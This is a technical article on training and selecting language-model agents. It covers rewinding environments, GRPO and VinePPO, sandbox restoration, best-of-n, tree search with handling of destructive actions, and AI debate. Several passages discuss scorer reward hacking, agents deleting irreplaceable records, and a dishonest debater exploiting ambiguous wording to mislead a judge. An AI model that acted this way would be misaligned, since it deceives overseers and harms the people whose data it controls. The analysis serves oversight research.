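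Taking two samples from one state requires rewinding to it, because separate runs almost never reach exactly the same state. The second sample is unnecessary if actions have deterministic results, because every sample would be the same. Adding a word to a text has a deterministic result, but sending an email to a customer does not.

### What rewinding makes learnable

A learner that can't rewind can still remove the bias if its set of candidate value functions satisfies a condition called Bellman completeness. Each candidate assigns a future reward to every action in every state. The set is complete if working out what any candidate implies about the step before always gives a function that is also in the set. This is hard to arrange, and adding functions to a complete set can make it incomplete.

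Mhammedi and colleagues use rewinding to avoid this condition. Their algorithm, SimGolf, runs a policy, returns to each state the policy visited, repeats *K* times the action it took there, and averages the results. In the renewal example, this reduces the spurious squared error from 1 to 1/*K*. SimGolf then discards the candidates that disagree too much with the averages and chooses its next policy by following the most optimistic candidate left.

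They prove that this works under two conditions. The first is that the set of candidates contains the true optimal value function. The second, coverability, limits how many really different situations the environment can produce. For each step of an episode there must be some distribution over states and actions such that no policy reaches any combination more than *C* times as often as that distribution does. The learner does not need to know the distribution. SimGolf then finds, with high probability, a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best, using a number of samples of order

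*H*⁵ *C*² log|*Q*| / ε⁴

where *H* is the number of steps in an episode and |*Q*| the number of candidates, leaving out smaller logarithmic factors. This is "learnable" in the theorist's sense of the word. Halving ε multiplies the bound by 16, and doubling the length of an episode multiplies it by 32.

The result covers a class of problems that nobody had previously shown to be learnable in general. In these problems, most of what the agent observes has nothing to do with its actions. The operations agent's screen, for example, might show news alerts and colleagues' calendars, which change regardless of what the agent does and make the number of possible screens practically unlimited. *C* is still at most the number of underlying states the agent can affect multiplied by the number of actions. The proof assumes that the screen determines the underlying state, and that the learner has a set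 of candidate methods for inferring the state from the screen, including the correct one.

SimGolf needs a search over all remaining candidates that no one knows how to do efficiently. Mhammedi and colleagues give a second algorithm that avoids this search but needs stronger conditions. The theorem shows that its two conditions are sufficient with rewinding, but they only conjecture that the conditions would be insufficient without it. The final policy runs without a simulator.

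Some experimental evidence suggests that rewinding helps. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* describes a procedure that often starts runs from the visited states the learner is most uncertain about. On Deep Sea, a benchmark where finding any reward takes deliberate exploration, many learners that earned nothing with restarts alone solved the task easily once they could rewind.

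### Groups of answers to one prompt

Developers of language models use a simpler comparison. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which dates from 2024, the model answers the same prompt several times, and a checker or judge gives each answer a reward. The *advantage* of answer *i* says how strongly, and in which direction, training should change its probability:

advantage of answer *i* = (*r_i* − μ) / σ

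Here *r_i* is the reward of answer *i*, μ is the mean reward of the group and σ is the standard deviation of those rewards. Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is ½ and every reward is ½ away from it, so the standard deviation is also ½. The advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the first and fourth answers more likely and the other two less likely.

The mean reward estimates how hard the prompt is for the current model. If one answer in four succeeds, the mean is ¼ and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so a success gets a larger advantage when most answers fail.

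A group of one gives no signal, because its mean is the single reward and the numerator is 0 however good the answer was. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator to make the result 0 rather than undefined. A larger group also gives no signal if every answer succeeds or every answer fails.

All the attempts must start from the same state. This is trivial for a maths problem, because the prompt is the whole state. If the operations agent makes eight attempts at clearing an inbox, someone has to restore the inbox to its original state seven times.

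### Rewinding to the middle of an answer

GRPO gives every word of an answer the same advantage. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step eight, the seven correct steps before it are penalised along with the mistake. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), addresses this by training a second model, the value network, to predict how likely a partial answer is to succeed. A step gets credit if the prediction rises after it. PPO can therefore work with a single rollout instead of a group, but how accurately it assigns credit depends on the value network's predictions.

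*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) replaced the predictions with estimates from sampled continuations. The method feeds each partial answer back to the model, samples nine continuations and uses the share that succeed as the value of that point. If three of nine succeed before a step and eight of nine succeed after it, the step has an advantage of 5/9. The name refers to a variant of a 2015 algorithm that did the same thing in other environments. Its inventors noted that it only works in environments where one can return to an intermediate state, which are rare outside text.

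On competition and school mathematics, this method took longer per training step than PPO but less time overall. A model with 1.1 billion parameters reached PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the steps and a third of the time. A 7-billion-parameter model did so in about 36% of the steps and two-thirds of the time.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also measured the value network's errors, using 256 continuations from each point as the truth. The network often rated hopeless partial answers as promising, and vice versa. At picking the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. Its errors grew towards the end of an answer, perhaps because late steps resemble the training data less. Resampling also has errors, but they come from chance and shrink with more samples, whereas running the same value network again doesn't reduce its bias. An estimate from nine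 continuations has a standard error of about 0.17 when the true success rate is one half.

Self-reset policy optimization, which Samanta and colleagues introduced in May 2026, tries to rewind only to the first error in a solution, rather than to every step as VinePPO does. The model answers a prompt until it gets a wrong answer, then reads its own solution and names the first faulty step. The method then cuts the text just before that step and samples four new continuations. It computes advantages within this group and applies them only to the new text. Four ordinary answers to the same prompt form a second group.

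In theory, the choice of which step to rewind to affects how many samples training needs. Suppose the model could do significantly better in only a tenth of the states it visits. Random rewinds would waste most of their samples on the other states. A perfect oracle for picking out the improvable states would reduce the number of sampled continuations needed for one reliable update by a factor of 100.

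In experiments, rewinding to a random step did about as well as GRPO, which doesn't rewind. Rewinding to the step the model had named gave the best result on seven of ten benchmarks with one base model and on six of ten with another. On programming problems, it reached a given pass rate two to three times faster than GRPO.

The size of the improvement is harder to judge. On the physics benchmark, the first model scored 45.5% against 26.9% for GRPO, but the standard deviation across three training runs was 11.8 points. On olympiad problems, the kind it was trained on, it scored 25.5%, against 25.0% for GRPO and 26.0% before training. The model is a usable but poor substitute for the oracle. The step it named was too late about half the time, which left the error in the shared beginning. At least one of four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of cases when the beginning was sound and in 16.3%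 when it contained the error.

In *Learning from the Irrecoverable*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to models that call tools such as a code interpreter. They take a failed run, keep the first half and sample several continuations. If any succeeds, the fatal step must lie in the second half; otherwise it lies in the first. Repeating this finds the fatal step in a 16-step run in about four rounds. They call a step "irrecoverable" if the model no longer succeeds after it, whether or not anyone can undo the action. The test can mislabel a step. If the model succeeds one time in ten from some point, four continuations will all fail about two times in three, and the search will then look for the fatal step too early in the run.

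These methods assume that tools update the state deterministically. This assumption is reasonable for a calculator, and for a code interpreter if someone restores its variables and files. It fails for any tool whose result depends on when the agent calls it or on what other people have done in the meantime.

### Matching states instead of restoring them

When rewinding is resource-intensive, training can instead use states that recur without it. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes GiGPO, a 2025 method that runs an agent several times from the same start, searches the rollouts for recurring states, and compares the actions the agent took in them. GiGPO requires restarting the environment but not rewinding it.

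Zhang and colleagues list results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters on two simulated benchmarks. In ALFWorld, the model completed 72.8% of household tasks after training with GRPO and about 86% after training with GiGPO. In WebShop, an imitation online shop, its success rate was 56.8% with GRPO and between 65.0% and 67.4% with GiGPO, depending on the variant.

One criticism is that two matched states may differ in ways the matching doesn't capture. In one ALFWorld task, the agent stood empty-handed at the same countertop twice. The two visits had the same summary, but on one the agent had already found the object it needed and moved it, so any action it took then was more likely to be followed by success than on the other visit.

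Comparing rollouts only by the page they reach can teach an agent to delete records that have no backup. Suppose eight rollouts of the operations agent all reach the page for the same customer record. In four, the agent has already made a backup and deletes the record, and all four runs succeed. In the other four, there is no backup and the agent keeps the record, but two of the runs fail for unrelated reasons. A comparison based only on the page gives deleting the record a success rate of 100% and keeping it 50%. A rewind would have avoided this, because the backup would have been either present for both actions or absent for both.

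Zhang and colleagues add a checklist of the agent's progress to each summary, so that two states match only if the agent had made the same progress in both. This raised success by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points over a strong baseline in four settings, and by about 4 and 5 points on WebShop with two newer models. Stricter matching reduces the bias from bad matches but adds noise, because it leaves fewer cases to compare. Their method accepts a comparison when as few as one other rollout supports each action, and gives such comparisons less weight. Their WebShop checklist also uses information from the program that scores the task, which a live shop would not provide.

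Some environments produce too few recurring states to match. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that states are hard to group when an agent works in a computer's command line. For that setting, it compares actions that have the same step number in different runs, such as the fifth action in one run and the fifth in another. The paper reports that this works in practice, but the comparison is much looser because one agent may be nearly finished at step five while the other is still looking for the right file.

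### Restoring a sandbox

The more direct approach is to make the environment restorable. A proper rewind requires saving the files, the running programs and the model's context at the same moment, just after an action has finished, as the crash-recovery system *Belayer* does. Saving only one of these can leave the model remembering events that are not reflected in the restored files. To save time, *Belayer* takes its snapshots while the model is composing its next response, since nothing else in the sandbox needs to run then.

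Even rare faults matter in long runs. In an experiment that made 0.5% of steps fail, about 9% of rollouts were affected. In one, the model mistook an artificial out-of-memory error for part of the task, tried to fix a memory problem, and missed the actual bug. A crash in the middle of an action is worse, because the system can't determine whether the action took effect, and repeating it may apply it twice. Restoring a snapshot from before the action removes this uncertainty. Recovery from environment failures was 1.5 to 3.5 times faster than with the baseline.

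The guarantee excludes writable remote services and storage shared with the host machine. This matters little for a programming agent, because most of what it changes is inside the sandbox. But the operations agent works with a mail server, a payment system and customers, all of which the guarantee excludes. If the sandbox allowed outgoing mail, eight attempts from one snapshot would send eight real emails, so the agent has to train on a mock mail server.

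### Real apps and mock apps

Tang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Open Models for Agentic Phone Use*, tested what this substitution costs and gains. Their system, PhoneBuddy, operates a phone by reading the screen and tapping. Real apps on real phones are slow and hard to reset, and some of their side effects are irreversible. The team therefore also used mock apps, which are working Android apps reconstructed from recordings of real ones. Developers can reset these at will. (A learned model of the environment could play a similar part.)

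The two environments also differ in how they produce rewards. A mock app exposes its internal state, so a simple program can check whether the agent booked the hotel. The real app keeps that information on a company's server, so the team had one model write criteria for each task and another judge the run against them from the screen. A run counted as a success only if it met every criterion.

All three versions of the agent began with the same training on recorded examples. One had no further training. The other two each had 50 steps of reinforcement learning, one on real apps and the other with half its rollouts on real apps and half on mock ones. The table shows the percentage of tasks each version completed.

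| Test | Examples only | Real apps | Real and mock apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single app, real phone | 34 | 54 | 62 |
| Mini-apps inside WeChat, real phone | 54 | 48 | 56 |
| Several apps, real phone | 22 | 20 | 18 |
| AndroidWorld benchmark | 60.3 | 77.2 | 83.2 |

Replacing half the real rollouts with mock ones did no obvious harm and probably helped. The evidence from real phones is limited, because each of the first three rows covers only 50 tasks. Across all 150, the mixed version completed 68 and the version trained only on real apps completed 61, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AndroidWorld results also favor the mixed version. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the resets from that of the more reliable rewards, because the mock apps supplied both.

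The agent did not improve at all on tasks that involve several apps. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because most of the mock tasks take place in a single app, so the agent got little practice at carrying information from one app to another. They also think such tasks need better long-term memory, which more varied mock apps might not provide. If the first explanation is right, the problem is an unrepresentative mock environment, which more resets would not fix.

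### Learning from one live history

OpenClaw is a personal agent that runs on a user's own computer. Wang and colleagues train the model behind it while people use it. Each request arrives once and gets one response before the conversation moves on. Like Cursor's live loop, their system has to learn from the result of that response, with no data on how other responses would have turned out.

Wang and colleagues keep GRPO's update rule but use a group of one, for which the usual formula always gives an advantage of 0. They therefore use the reward itself as the advantage. A judge model assigns the reward based on the agent's response and what came next, such as the user's reply or a tool's output. The reward is +1 if the response seems to have worked, −1 if it seems to have failed and 0 if the outcome is unclear. The system updates the agent's model after every 16 samples.

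Updates are noisier without the group mean. Suppose the agent chooses at random between two equally good phrasings, and the user is happy with either. In a group, both would earn the same reward and have an advantage of 0. With a single response, the phrasing the agent happened to use gets an advantage of +1. These effects cancel out over many requests, because subtracting the same number from the reward of every possible response doesn't change the average update. But the update from a batch of 16 may mostly reflect which requests were easy.

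The judge introduces bias that more data won't remove. Wang and colleagues instruct it to treat a tool result without an error as a sign that the action worked. If the operations agent deletes the only copy of a record, the database confirms the deletion and the judge can award +1. The customer may not complain until three months later, in a different conversation. The judge can also penalise a good response when a user simply changes their mind, because it must count a request for changes as negative feedback.

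The system also uses a second signal that partly replaces the missing comparison. If the user says "you should have checked the file first", the judge turns this into a short hint. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and computes how likely the model would then have been to produce each word of its response. Training moves the model towards those probabilities, so that it learns to respond as if it had received the hint. This reruns the model, which is easy, without resetting the environment. But nobody finds out whether the hinted response would have worked, so if the user was wrong about the file, the model learns the user's mistake.

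Hints can also make training unstable, because a single hint may greatly change the probability of a word. Wang and colleagues cap these changes and choose, from several candidate hints, the one that changes the model's likely words least. In a test with mathematical tool use, responses grew longer during training. By the end, half of them hit the length limit without the cap, compared with a fifth with it.

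The test of the live system used three simulated users, played by another language model: a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, each with a preference about style. The student, for instance, didn't want answers that looked AI-generated, with bold text and numbered lists. The score was the number of sessions before the agent met the user's preference unprompted three times in a row. When the three users shared one model, this took an average of 10.3 sessions with both the judge's scores and hints, 14.1 with scores alone and 29.7 with hints alone. Two systems that store notes about the user, without changing the model, took 14.5 and 14.9. When each user had a separate model, the advantage over the note-taking systems disappeared, at 15.0 sessions against 15.1.

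These results show that an agent can learn a preference from a single stream of conversation in a reasonable number of sessions. They are also close to the best case for learning without comparisons. A user can see at a glance whether an answer contains bold text, so the next message is a good guide to whether the response was right, and the user can fix a bad response by asking again. It is harder to tell whether an agent was right to delete a record, and correcting a wrong deletion takes more than another request.

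## Best-of-n and tree search: ranking proposals or trying them out

Group-based training changes a model by comparing several of its attempts. The same kind of comparison can improve a single decision by a model already in use. In *best-of-n* sampling, the model draws *n* candidates independently, a scorer rates each one, and the system keeps the highest-rated one. The scorer may be a program that checks answers or a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts how people would rate an answer.

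That definition is enough for texts, but for actions it covers two procedures with very different requirements. The operations agent could write eight plans for clearing an inbox, have the scorer rank them, and carry out only the best one, which takes eight runs of the model and no resets of the environment. Or it could carry out all eight plans and have the scorer rank the resulting inboxes. As in group-based training, this takes eight copies of the environment or seven restarts. Both procedures are called best-of-n, so a reader can't tell from the name whether a method needs resets.

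### Eight attempts or eight proposals

Suppose an attempt has a 30% chance of succeeding and a 2% chance of doing permanent harm. Eight independent attempts then have a 94% chance (1 − 0.7⁸) of at least one success and a 15% chance (1 − 0.98⁸) of at least one harm. Discarding a sandbox removes any harm done inside it, but harm to a live system remains. Stopping at the first success reduces the risk, but if only failed attempts do harm, the chance of harm is still about 6%, three times that of a single attempt. Live attempts also wouldn't be independent, since each would start from the state the last one left.

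If the agent ranks eight proposals and executes one, the company is exposed to a single action. But 94% is then only the probability that at least one of the eight proposals is good. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls this probability "coverage" and points out that it can keep rising with more samples while the ability to select the right candidate stops improving. Selection is also harder here because the scorer has to predict what a plan will do without seeing the result.

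*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a scorer that simply approves or rejects. A proposal is right with probability *p*. The scorer approves a right proposal with probability τ and a wrong one with probability *f*, and the system executes a random approved proposal, or nothing if there are none. A proposal is then both right and approved with probability *a* = τ*p*, and approved at all with probability *s* = *a* + *f*(1 − *p*). The chance of success is

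(*a*/*s*) × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*]

The part in square brackets approaches 1 as *n* grows, so *a*/*s* is a ceiling. The last two rows of this table both assume that the scorer approves 90% of right proposals and 20% of harmless wrong ones, but the rows differ in how often it approves harmful ones.

| Procedure | Success | Permanent harm |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 30% | 2% |
| Eight attempts on the live system | 94% | 15% |
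| Eight proposals, 20% of harmful ones approved | 65% | 1% |
| Eight proposals, 90% of harmful ones approved | 63% | 4% |

In the third row, more proposals would hardly help, because the ceiling is 66%. Cutting false approvals from 20% to 5% would raise the ceiling to 89%. In the fourth row, selection doubles both the success rate and the rate of harm. This could easily happen to the operations agent, because a plan to delete every duplicate record sounds reasonable, and its wording doesn't show that one of the "duplicates" is the only copy.

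### How far selection moves the output

Selection changes what the system does even though the model stays the same. Researchers usually measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each output of the selecting system, this takes the logarithm of how many times more probable selection has made it, and then averages over outputs. The standard formula for best-of-n is

log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

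For *n* = 8, this is 2.08 − 0.875 = 1.20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A selected output is therefore, on geometric average, about 3.3 times as probable as it would be without selection.

Many papers treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As *n* increases, the formula grows without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula is accurate when the *n* samples are unlikely to include duplicates, as with long texts.

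The bound grows slowly, reaching only 5.9 nats at *n* = 1,000. That is reassuring if selection is meant to leave the model's general abilities intact, but the bound barely constrains the rates of rare events. If the scorer chose a harmful plan whenever there was one among the eight, the rate of harm would rise from 2% to 15%, yet that change would account for only 0.18 nats. No scorer could raise the rate further, because it can pick a harmful plan only if the model has proposed one. Even with the worst scorer, then, ranking eight proposals is no more likely to cause harm than executing all eight on the live system.

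### When the scorer is wrong

Best-of-n picks out the candidates that the scorer overrates, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the item most. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies this "winner's curse" to best-of-n and proves, under fairly mild assumptions, that the true quality of the selected output changes direction at most once as *n* grows. If quality rises and then starts to fall, more samples won't make it rise again.

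A scorer can be very accurate on average and still cause this. Suppose it overrates 1% of a model's possible answers by half the full scale and is exactly right about the rest. Its mean squared error is only 0.01 × 0.5², or 0.0025. But a batch of 100 answers has a 63% chance of containing at least one overrated answer, which may well be selected. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that in the worst case the resulting loss in true quality grows as √(*n*ε²), where ε² is the scorer's mean squared error. With ε² = 0.0025, that is 0.1 for four samples and 0.5 for 100, ignoring constants. Using too few samples can also hurt, since they may include no good answer. They also show that even the best choice of *n* can leave a loss of order ε^(2/3), whereas a more careful selection rule achieves order ε.

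Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate where the decline sets in. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-rated right answer beats the highest-rated wrong one. With few samples, this depends mostly on the average ratings of right and wrong answers. With many, it depends on which group has more extreme ratings. Suppose both sets of ratings follow bell curves, with means μ_c for correct and μ_w for wrong answers and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers vary more, the top wrong answer catches up at roughly

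*n*∗ = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

If correct answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, *n*∗ is about 7. Reducing the wrong answers' standard deviation to 1.25 raises *n*∗ to about 3,000. So a developer who knows the scorer only approximately can't say in advance whether eight samples are too many.

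Experiments show that best-of-n results can get worse as the number of samples grows. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small Llama model answer school mathematics problems and used a reward model to choose among its answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The decline starts sooner when the reward model's training labels are noisy. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a finding by Dubois and colleagues that with 25% label noise, roughly the rate at which human raters disagree, results get worse beyond 16 samples.

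With a good scorer, best-of-n can select from far more samples without losing accuracy. Huang and colleagues tested it with 8,192 samples on school mathematics. Compared with no selection, it lowered accuracy by a relative 5.6% with the smallest of four reward models and raised it by a relative 13.1% with the largest. With the largest, their own more cautious method did no better than best-of-n.

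Yu and colleagues reduce the decline by subtracting a penalty for unfamiliarity. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers, and treat a large prediction error as a sign that the rating is unreliable. With the penalty, accuracy at 512 samples was 81.1% on the mathematics problems and 11.0% on the reasoning tasks. Ranking by familiarity alone scored 22.1% on the reasoning tasks, so including the reward model's rating lowered accuracy there. For an agent that can delete things, preferring familiar actions seems a sensible default. But the network learns what is typical from the model's own answers, so a mistake the model makes often will look familiar.

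When a model gets a mathematics problem wrong, the harm is limited to that answer, and a developer who finds that 512 samples are too many can go back to 16. Khalaf and colleagues' procedure for finding the best *n* needs a set of candidates whose true quality has been measured. Measuring the quality of irreversible actions by trying them would mean making mistakes that can't be undone.

The best procedure also depends on how much harm a bad selection does. Suppose that one permanent harm cancels out 20 successes. A single attempt from the table is then worth 0.30 − 20 × 0.02, or −0.10 successes on average. Ranking eight proposals with the scorer that usually rejects harmful ones is worth about +0.46. With the scorer that usually approves them, ranking is worth about −0.21, so the company would be better off without selection, even though selection has doubled its success rate. If the company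 could reverse the harm by giving up one success, ranking with the same scorer would be worth +0.59.

### Judging completed runs

A system with enough copies of the environment can judge what happened instead of forecasting it. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) had an agent carry out each task ten times in virtual machines. A model compared the screen before and after each action and wrote a short factual account of what had changed. Another model read all ten accounts and chose the best run.

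On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, this raised the success rate of an agent based on GPT-5 from 62.6% to 69.9%. Splitting the ten runs between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 raised it to 72.6%. The gain depended heavily on the judge. With the smaller GPT-5 Mini, single runs succeeded 49.8% of the time. Choosing among runs raised this to 60.2% when the judge compared the accounts side by side, but only to 50.4% when a different judge rated each run separately.

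Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues contrast their method with ranking proposed actions at every step, which commits the agent to one path and may make it miss an easier one. They left out eight of the benchmark's 369 tasks, as is common practice, because these needed Google Drive credentials the sandbox did not have. An outside account that the tester can't copy is a much bigger problem for the operations agent than for a benchmark. Even after finding a good run in a sandbox, the company would have to repeat it on the live system, where a customer may have sent a message in the meantime.

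### Searching a website by going back

Running every attempt from start to finish wastes effort when several share the same good beginning. *Agent Alpha* (2026), which describes a search method for computer-use agents, criticises whole-run selection on this ground, and because the runs can't learn from one another. Tree search instead branches from intermediate states. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, introduced a version for websites that works as follows:

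1. The search keeps a list of states it could explore next, each with a score, and goes to the one with the highest score.
2. A model looks at the screenshots so far and judges whether the task is complete (1), on track (0.5) or failing (0). The search averages 20 such judgments into a score for the current state.
3. If the score is high enough, or the search has examined 20 states, it stops and returns to the best state it has found.
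4. Otherwise, the agent proposes up to five next actions. The states they lead to join the list under the current state's score until the search has examined them.
5. The search moves to the most promising state on the list, which may be on a different branch.

Moving to another branch requires backtracking. The browser's back button isn't reliable enough, because it can lose the agent's position on the page or text it has typed. Koh and colleagues therefore reset the environment and replay the recorded actions that led to the chosen state. This works if the site responds identically each time, which they assume.

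With GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, search raised the success rate from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of websites. On VisualWebArena, where tasks also involve images, the rate rose from 18.9% to 26.4%. On a subset of 200 VisualWebArena tasks, it rose from 24.5% to 37.0%. When the agent instead chose among completed runs, its success rate levelled off at about 30% after seven runs. Replacing the scorer with the benchmark's own success signal raised tree search's success rate to 43.5%, which removed only about a tenth of the remaining failures.

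Koh and colleagues warn that a deployed system would have to prevent the search from taking destructive actions, such as placing an order, which is hard to undo. They suggest blocking such actions with a classifier or hand-written rules, or searching in a learned simulator of the site. They also note that tree search can apply a rule like this before each step, whereas choosing among completed runs requires executing every run to the end.

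Without such a rule, replaying actions can be worse than not going back at all, because the replay resends any email sent along the path.

### WebOperator's point of no return

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, December 2025) describes a tree search that doesn't assume every action is reversible. It combines ranking proposals with trying them out. A model writes a checklist of subgoals for the task, then rates each proposed action by how far it would advance them. The search executes only the action it selects. It generally tries safe actions first and puts off *destructive* ones, which Dihan and colleagues define as those that change lasting data, such as records on the server or the browser's stored cookies. This definition covers more than irreversible actions, since it includes changes that are easy to undo.

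WebOperator checks for destructive actions twice. Before acting, it flags most button clicks, along with presses of the Enter key after filling in a field. After acting, it checks the requests the browser sent to the server. A GET request normally retrieves data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests normally change it. If it finds that the action changed something, WebOperator marks every earlier state as invalid and starts a new tree with the current page as its root. After deleting a record, for example, the operations agent would stop considering plans that start with the record still in place.

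For ordinary backtracking, WebOperator jumps to the nearest page that has its own address and stays the same when refreshed, then repeats only the remaining steps in a parallel browser tab. If the page in that tab no longer matches the stored version, WebOperator abandons the attempt and leaves the original tab as it was.

WebOperator completed 54.6% of WebArena tasks with GPT-4o. On 129 tasks from WebVoyager, which uses real websites, it completed 63.6%, compared with 48.8% for an earlier agent, AgentOccam. Better search accounts for only a small part of the improvement over Koh and colleagues' 19.2% on WebArena, because WebOperator also proposes better actions. On a subset of 155 WebArena tasks, its basic agent completed 47.7%, and better proposals alone raised this to 54.8%. Adding simple tree search lowered it to 51.6%. Handling destructive actions and jumping to saved pages left the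 overall figure unchanged, a better rule for choosing the next action raised it to 58.7%, and the parallel tab raised it to 60.0%. The complete search therefore added about eight of the 155 tasks to what better proposals achieved alone.

Only about 37% of the actions that the first check flagged turned out to be destructive. The rest were false alarms, which mostly waste time. The figure doesn't count the destructive actions that the check missed, and its rules can miss several kinds. The first check treats every link as safe, although a link can cancel a subscription or confirm a deletion. It exempts buttons with labels such as "search" and "export", although an export could send customer data to the wrong place. It also treats everything a logged-out user does as safe, including submitting a public contact form. The second check catches some of these cases, but it misses changes on badly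 designed sites that modify data in response to a GET request.

The second check also comes too late to prevent harm. Starting a new tree stops the agent from relying on a record that no longer exists, but it doesn't bring the record back. Dihan and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can miss unusual actions and describe the parallel tab as a reliable backup. The tab can reveal that a page has changed, but it is logged in to the same account on the same server. If the steps it repeats include a destructive action that both checks missed, the agent will carry out that action a second time.

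## Debate and the questioning of earlier copies

Ranking proposals before acting relies on a scorer that must judge a plan without seeing its effects. Debate is a way to help a weak scorer. Two models, usually copies of the same one, argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who understands less than they do picks the winner. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise systems whose work people can't check directly.

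The hope is that the honest debater wins, because a false answer needs false support somewhere and the opponent can direct the judge to it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One model writes a large change to a codebase, and another claims that a function in it returns a wrong value. The first traces through the function, the second disputes a step that calls a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the live system runs a different version, so the judge now only has to look up a version number. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) compares a debate to a game of Go, which follows one line of play out of very many but still gives evidence of which player is stronger.

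Experiments give some support for debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three studies in which human and model judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that most positive findings come from set-ups that keep reference material from the judge, and that a liar can win by being more convincing. Buhl and colleagues agree that experiments have not so far shown the benefit when the judge has the same information as the debaters. This limitation matters less for the operations agent, whose supervisor hasn't read the records, than for a reasoning problem that the judge can see in full.

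### A lie that depends on the word "between"

There are four primes from 0 to 10: 2, 3, 5 and 7. Suppose a dishonest debater says there are five, claiming that there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The debate can continue on only one of these claims. The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent disputes the first, or 5 and 7 if the opponent disputes the second, and either list looks fine by itself.

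| Meaning of "between" | Primes between 0 and 5 | Primes between 5 and 10 | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends included | 2, 3, 5 | 5, 7 | The total counts 5 twice |
| Only the upper end included | 2, 3, 5 | 7 | The second claim |
| Only the lower end included | 2, 3 | 5, 7 | The first claim |
| Neither end included | 2, 3 | 7 | Both claims |

The argument fails under every meaning, but where it fails depends on the meaning. The opponent has to choose where to attack before it learns which meaning the debater will use.

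With primes, the opponent could ask for a definition. That stops working when a precise definition is longer than the judge has time to read. The same trick works with ordinary words. A debater might argue that a customer record has a copy, and that deleting a record that has a copy is harmless. If "copy" means another record about the same customer, the first claim is true and the second is false. If it means a record that matches in every field, the second is true and the first may be false.

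### Questioning a copy from before the choice

Beth Barnes and Christiano added *cross-examination* to debate in 2020, so that a debater can't wait to choose a convenient meaning. In the primes example, it works like this:

1. The debater makes its two claims, and the system saves its context at that point.
2. The opponent asks a copy running from the saved context whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5 and whether it includes 10. The copy has no information about which claim the debate will turn to.
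3. Suppose the copy answers "more than 5 and up to 10". The opponent disputes the second claim, because only 7 fits.
4. If the debater now lists 5 and 7, the opponent shows the judge the copy's answer, and the judge rules against the debater for contradicting itself.

If a debater's copies always give the same meaning, the debater is committed to it, so the opponent can attack the claim it makes false. If the copies give different meanings, their answers contradict each other.

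Cross-examination rewinds the debater to an earlier state and resamples its answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes two ways to do this. Engineers can run several copies of the model or, with fewer resources, ask the same model the question with the earlier messages of the debate removed from its context. Human debaters can't be copied, but an experiment can imitate the method by sending a teammate out of the room early in the debate and later having them answer from the notes made before they left.

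Because models answer partly at random, one question may not be enough to expose a contradiction. If copies contradict the debater's current position at least half the time, five questions will produce a contradiction with a probability of at least about 97%. But repeated questions can also make an honest debater look inconsistent. If an honest copy misspeaks 2% of the time, an opponent who asks 20 questions has a 33% chance of getting at least one slip to quote. The judge should therefore see how often each answer came up, not just the answer the opponent selects.

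### From PSPACE to NEXP

Theorists measure how much cross-examination adds using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They model the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and assume that both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power. Under these assumptions, the original form of debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Debate with cross-examination can settle any question in NEXP, the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP contains all of PSPACE and, most theorists believe, much more.

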